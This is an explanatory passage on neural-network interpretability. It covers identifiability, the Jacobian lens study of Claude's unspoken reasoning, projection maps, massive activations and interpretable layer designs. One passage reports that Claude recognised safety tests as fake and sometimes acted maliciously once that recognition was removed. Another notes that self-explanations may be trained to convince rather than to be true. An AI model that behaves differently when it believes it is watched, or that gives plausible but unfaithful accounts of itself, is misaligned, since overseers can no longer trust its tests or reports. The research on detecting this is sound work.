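In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations. Méloux and colleagues argue in their dead salmon paper that many questions in interpretability fail this condition, and that this explains other familiar problems. If many explanations fit the observations, small choices by researchers can determine which one they find, and the explanations may disagree about new inputs. Méloux and colleagues admit that identifiability is only an analogy for now, because researchers rarely state their questions precisely enough to apply the formal definition.

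Some of this ambiguity is harmless. "A and B" and "A or B" are translations of each other once the reader knows which of the high and low values stands for true and which for false. If a network has two copies of a circuit, both explanations are true, and a complete account would mention both. The ambiguity is serious when explanations predict different results for some input or edit that nobody has tried. Testing it would decide between them, but in a large network it may be hard to find.

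Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that post hoc interpretation is hopeless. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against meaningful alternatives. A comparison with random networks is only the first test. They judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control the network, not by whether it is the only correct one.

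Guide Labs raises a related objection to post hoc explanations. Two equally accurate networks can have different internals, so their explanations for the same input may contradict each other. This is the Rashomon effect again, which Rudin instead uses as a reason to expect good interpretable models.

The strength of the objection depends on what the explanation is for. An account of how a bank's model rejected an applicant can be true even if another model would have reached its decision differently. But if a scientist wants to learn which genes cause a disease, an equally accurate model that relies on other genes is a serious problem, and just as serious when both models are short lists of rules.

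Guide Labs responds by using the same concept list, mask for missing words and method of adding up contributions in every training run. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but they could still disagree. For example, one run could give "criminal trials" a large contribution to a word and another could give it almost none.

### Unspoken steps in Claude's reasoning

The most capable language models are opaque, so understanding how they work requires post hoc methods. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use while working out an answer but don't write down.

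Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying by the output layer's weights then gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

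One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer matching the replacement in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

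Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". If swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contains some "8", both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether their word directions mattered more than the rest of the activation. They built a separate direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Finally, they swapped concepts on 90 questions using one part at a time.

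| What the researchers swapped | Answers that matched the new concept |
|---|---|
| Word part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mostly by changing the word coordinates in later layers. A method that ranks directions by variance, such as PCA, could easily have missed the part that mattered most.

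Only some of what Claude does depends on these directions. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one and asked Claude to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests.

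The swaps don't always work. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about, for example, a country's capital or language. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, and its results in the first third of the network are mostly noise. The identifiability problem remains too, because an activation can be split into word directions in many ways and the researchers have to choose a split that uses few of them.

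The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside comments on the comparison. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from two developers of the theory, who see close parallels but also differences. For example, about 25 word directions can be active at once, though many of the words overlap in meaning, whereas human working memory usually holds three or four items. Also in the collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

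Readers can accept the results of the swaps and still reject the comparison with the brain. Some descriptions of the study go further than its evidence. Anthropic's plain-language summary, for example, states that without these representations Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but in the experiments Claude's performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out the steps. The narrower claim, that Claude often uses these directions for unspoken intermediate steps, passed several tests that could have refuted it.

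### Both camps and three alternatives

Madsen and colleagues (2024) argue that neither explaining models after training nor designing them to be interpretable has achieved faithful explanations. They describe a cycle in post hoc research where someone proposes a method, many papers adopt it, and later work discredits it. For instance, methods for measuring which inputs matter often disagree with one another, and their faithfulness varies with the model and the task.

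Interpretability by design has disappointed in similar ways. In older language models with attention, the output depended on a weighted sum over positions in the text, and researchers took the weights to show which words mattered. But another network had already mixed information between positions, so a large weight on the position of "not" didn't necessarily mean that "not" was important.

Neural module networks answer a question by running a small readable program, such as one that finds the matching items and then picks the largest number. Each step is itself an opaque network, and nothing guarantees that it does what its name suggests. Concept leakage is another reason to test built-in labels.

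Madsen and colleagues suggest three ways out, all of which shape the model during training without restricting its architecture.

A model can also be trained to suit an explanation method. For example, a selector might pick a few words from a text, and the model learns to predict from those words alone. If the two are trained together, the selector can learn to signal the answer through which words it picks. It might always choose the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one, which gives away the answer without explaining it. Training them separately prevents this, but the explanations may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

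Faithfulness is easy to measure if a model's training includes texts with missing words. Researchers can remove the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. They can then search for the explanation that does best on this test, but the search is hard because even a short text allows an enormous number of ways to select words. The same idea was later used to train Steerling-8B on masked text.

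A language model asked to explain its own answer could in principle draw on the computation that produced it. But people write or approve the explanations it learns from, and they don't know how the model works. Training therefore rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are true. Madsen and colleagues know of no solution to this.

They present all three as early ideas and acknowledge that the existing approaches may serve different needs. Intrinsic models may suit critical decisions, while post hoc methods may suit work such as drug discovery, where a laboratory experiment can check each hypothesis.

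### Weaker guarantees, less accuracy or less use

Post hoc explanations come with weaker guarantees. A linear concept layer makes the contributions to a score exact by design, while anyone analysing an ordinary network has to show by experiment that an explanation predicts the effects of an edit. But the concept layer's guarantee covers only the part of the model that the designer constrained, and it doesn't ensure that the labels are right.

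The evidence that post hoc explanations are less accurate is mixed. Training a network on concepts chosen in advance helps with those concepts, as the comparison with probes on the bird photographs showed. But analyzing an ordinary network can find something true that nobody thought to build in, such as steps in Claude's reasoning that don't appear in its output. Rudin's argument shows that a simplified imitation of a network will be wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that every statement about a network's internals will be wrong.

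Whether post hoc explanations are less useful depends on the decision. A judge can check three rules by hand and see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs 130 answers, and if 1% of answers are wrong, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error. When a short list of rules predicts equally well, there is little reason to prefer an opaque model with a post hoc explanation.

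An interpretable substitute is much less useful for checking an opaque model already in use. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that Claude had recognised the test as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, Claude sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. A separate interpretable model could not have revealed this, because the behaviour depended on Claude's internal representations.

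## Whether interpreting after training leaves the architecture unrestricted

Anthropic could apply the Jacobian lens to Claude without changing Claude's architecture. This freedom is the main attraction of post hoc methods. Lipton values them because they don't reduce accuracy, and adds that deep networks have an advantage for post hoc interpretation because they learn rich representations that a researcher can visualise or cluster. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well.

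In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the fullest case for separating the explanation from the model. Their method, LIME, changes an input in many small ways, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. They used it to explain how two very different models, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network, judged the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were bar charts of word weights.

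They argue that a designer can then use whatever model is most accurate, switch easily to a better one, and compare two models on the same terms. They also admit that explanations of different predictions may be inconsistent with one another, and that some legal settings may require exact explanations.

LIME uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation, apart from differences caused by randomly altering the inputs. Maps of their activations can differ, because activations depend on how each network computes the function.

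### The same function with a different map

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP need only a matrix of numbers, which can be obtained from any neural network. Drawing the map doesn't change the network's weights, so it doesn't affect its accuracy. Interpreting after training therefore leaves the architecture unrestricted in the sense that these methods can run on any network, but they may be more informative about some networks than others.

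In the two-unit layer from the section on PCA, unit 1 is 0 or 6 and unit 2 is 0 or 2, depending on two independent features. If both are ReLU units, multiplying unit 2's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes it output 0 or 20. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same sums as before.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of unit 1 | 0 or 6 | 0 or 6 |
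| Values of unit 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 20 |
| Variances | 9 and 1 | 9 and 100 |
| First principal component | Unit 1 (90% of variance) | Unit 2 (92% of variance) |
| Closest combination to "no, no" | "no, yes" (distance 2) | "yes, no" (distance 6) |

A map of the first component shows feature 1 but not feature 2 in the original network, and feature 2 but not feature 1 in the rescaled one. Rescaling also changes the nearest neighbours, so t-SNE and UMAP start from different affinities. Both networks give the same output for every input, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which map is right.

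The same rescaling works on any ReLU unit with any positive factor. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a greater freedom in representations surrounded only by linear operations, such as simple word embeddings. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next step multiplies by $M^{-1}$, the output stays the same, but $M$ can stretch and skew the cloud of points almost arbitrarily.

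Rotating the activations preserves every distance and angle, so all three methods give the same map, apart from its orientation and random variation between runs. The table shows what generally happens under other changes.

| Change to the activations | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP with Euclidean distance | t-SNE or UMAP with cosine dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the cloud or reorder the units | Same | Same | Same |
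| Add the same vector to every activation | Same | Same | Different |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | Same shape | Same | Same |
| Multiply units by different numbers | Different | Different | Different |
| Scale each activation to length one | Different | Different | Same |

Standardising the data, by dividing each unit by its standard deviation, makes the original and rescaled networks give the same map. But the two features then have equal variance, so PCA can't rank one above the other, and a unit that contains only faint noise would count as much as any other. Standardising also can't undo a matrix that mixes units. Whitening can, because it removes the correlations between units and gives every direction the same variance, but PCA then has no basis for ranking directions.

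Training often produces very uneven scales in transformers, even when nobody rescales the network like this, though the scales it learns may be meaningful.

### A few very large values

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four early transformer language models whose activations have 768 units. In the later layers, one to five units dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In one layer of XLNet, a single unit accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

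They then set units to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The units that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. A map based on those similarities would mostly reflect a few units, and not necessarily important ones. After they standardised the units' values, the similarities agreed better with human judgements of which words are alike.

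But these units are sometimes useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in many modern language models, unusually large dimensions in the last layer help predict common words. A researcher who suppresses them to get a clearer map also suppresses something the model uses. Most of these dimensions aren't outliers in earlier layers, so the choice of layer affects which units dominate the map.

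Language models also produce massive activations, which are extreme values on particular tokens, usually the first one in the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of the first token's activation rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the models they plotted. They prove that this forces the activations to lie mostly along one direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Before centring, the share of the total squared length along the leading direction is at least

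$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first.

For example, suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first activation has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The leading direction then accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length. Centring the data, as PCA does, barely changes this. The map would show the first token on one side and the other 99 bunched together, and a caption saying that it captures almost all the variance would be correct. When Queipo-de-Llano's team blocked the step that produces the massive activation in LLaMA 3 8B, the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

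Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) had to adjust their method when they mapped GPT-2 and LLaMA in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They usually left out the first token. They also scaled activations to length one before comparing layers, because the longer activations of later layers would otherwise have dominated the comparison, and they used cosine dissimilarity for UMAP. Even so, a few stray points sometimes squeezed the rest of the LLaMA map into a small area.

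With these adjustments, they found that the outputs of attention and of the MLPs (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) occupy different regions in the middle layers of both models. So it is possible to make good maps of transformers, but only if one knows what to remove.

What to remove may depend on the model. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 versions of recent open models. The largest activation was 132 in one Qwen3.5 model and 696,320 in a Gemma 3 model. Larger models in the same family usually had higher peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. In one series of checkpoints, the peak rose from 7,648 at 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 at 20 trillion.

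They wanted to help engineers store activations with fewer bits, and they didn't draw maps. Still, the range suggests that preparation suited to one family may not suit another. The ease of switching that Ribeiro and colleagues describe for LIME doesn't necessarily extend to maps.

### Normalisation, position and routing

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In most modern models, the next layer doesn't read this total directly. A normalisation step comes first, often RMSNorm, which divides the activation $h$ by its root mean square and multiplies each unit by a learned gain $g_i$:

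$$\tilde{h}_i = g_i\, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of units. Suppose the first tokens of two texts have the activations (1000, 1, 2, 0) and (1000, 2, 0, 1), and all gains are 1. After normalisation they are about (2, 0.002, 0.004, 0) and (2, 0.004, 0, 0.002). The massive value has shrunk to 2, and the distance between the tokens has fallen from 2.4 to 0.005. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this effect in real models, where normalisation makes such tokens nearly identical. A map made before this step can therefore differ greatly from one made after it, and only the later one shows what the next layer reads.

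Normalisation also weakens the rescaling argument for the residual stream itself. If we stretched one of its units, the root mean square would change by a different factor for each token, so the next weights couldn't undo the stretch. They could undo a rotation, but rotations don't affect the maps.

The gains reintroduce the problem after normalisation. Multiplying them into the next layer's weights and then setting the gains to 1 leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the variances of the normalised activations. Two researchers could draw different maps of the same model if one counts the gains as part of the normalisation and the other counts them as part of the next layer.

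How a model represents word order also matters. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and Ning and colleagues saw the resulting waves throughout the network. LLaMA instead rotates queries and keys inside the attention heads. LLaMA's maps showed a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. The researchers couldn't tell whether the position system caused this pattern or tokens become more alike as they have more preceding text to draw on. When a researcher compares words from different positions, the differences on the map may therefore reflect position rather than meaning.

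Models can also organise the same kind of text differently. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) modelled activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as collections of local clusters. Gemma's clusters were mostly based on the type of token, and Llama's more on meaning. A map coloured by topic would probably look more orderly for Llama, but that alone wouldn't show that Gemma encodes less information about topics.

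*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) used PCA to compare how several models represent requests presented in different contexts. The separation between contexts varied substantially from model to model, and Mistral-7B showed comparatively distinct groups. This could mean that Mistral distinguishes the contexts better, or only that the distinction accounts for more of the variance in its representations.

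Mixture-of-experts models raise a more basic difficulty. A router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The hidden units of the unused experts have no activations to record for that token, so the activation matrix has gaps.

Filling the gaps with zeros would create clusters. Suppose each token goes to one expert and every activation has length 1. Tokens sent to different experts share no active units, so they are always $\sqrt{2}$ apart, even if they mean nearly the same thing. The map would mostly show which expert each token went to. A researcher can avoid this by mapping each expert separately, but then can't compare tokens across experts. Mapping the residual stream works for all tokens, though it leaves out what happens inside the experts.

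Routing in mixture-of-experts models may reduce extreme values. Chen and colleagues found that peak values in two such models were 23.4 and 14.0 times lower than in ordinary models of similar total size from the same families. They caution that two pairs can't establish that routing is the cause, since the models may also differ in how they were trained.

### Designing a network for later analysis

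If some networks are easier to analyse than others, a designer might choose an easier one. The evidence on massive activations shows that this is possible, although not every change works. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but massive activations formed there again. The experiment tested only one kind of redesign, so it does not establish the title's general claim. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work that reduced outliers by changing the attention mechanism. The optimiser matters as well. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Park and colleagues replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights that lacked the usual outliers.

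Anthropic made a change specifically for interpretability in 2022. Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage neurons from responding to several unrelated things by replacing the nonlinear function in the MLPs with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Large values suppress small ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

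In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, but adding another normalisation step after SoLU brought performance back to about normal.

That repair may also have undone part of the benefit. Normalisation enlarges a vector that is small overall, so a spread-out feature can be faint in the activations that researchers inspect but much stronger when it reaches the next layer. The researchers found evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way while making others easier to read. A PCA map of the activations before normalisation could miss the faint features for the same reason it missed unit 2 in the original two-unit network. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement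 on balance, because people could understand more of the neurons.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the MLP so that researchers could analyse its weights directly. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them together, with no other nonlinear function. Any output of the layer then has the form $x^\top Q x$, where the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights, and can be split exactly into

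$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Here $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $Q$. If the output is the product of two inputs, for instance, the split is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

In models that recognise handwritten digits, a few eigenvectors preserved almost all the accuracy, and many of them looked like strokes of the digit. Some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, showing that a model had overfitted. In a language model, the researchers found a small circuit that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not".

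They also tried a puzzle in which researchers had to work out the hidden rule a classifier had learned. The rule labeled an image "true" if it resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear model on the task and could read the rule from a single eigenvector, without using any input data. The method did not work on the puzzle's original architecture.

Bilinear layers reached the same loss as the standard alternative in the same training time, and a marginally worse loss with the same amount of data. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of an exact description of each layer, although tracing a computation through many layers is still difficult.

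Bilinear layers also don't solve the rescaling problem completely. The analysis combines the incoming and outgoing weights, so the scale of the hidden units makes no difference, but the scale of the inputs does. If an earlier layer outputs $10x_1$ instead of $x_1$ and the bilinear weights compensate, the same product becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{40}(10x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{40}(10x_1 - x_2)^2$$

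Both splits are exact, but they suggest different patterns to a reader.

### Formal and practical freedom

Formally, projection maps place no restriction on the architecture. This matters most to people who have no say in the design, such as outside researchers examining a finished model. They can always draw a map and then test it with interventions, without reducing the model's accuracy.

A designer who wants the later analysis to succeed has less freedom in choosing an architecture. Researchers apply the eigenvector method after training, but it requires bilinear layers. Maps work with any layer, but the optimiser, the normalisation and the routing affect what a map shows and how much preparation it needs. Choosing an architecture for accuracy alone may make some analyses unreliable and others impossible.

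How much performance a designer must give up to avoid this depends on how much of the network they want to understand. Bilinear layers and SoLU with the extra normalisation reduce performance only slightly, but they make only parts of the network easier to analyse. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier let people follow some computations from input to output, but they need far more computation.
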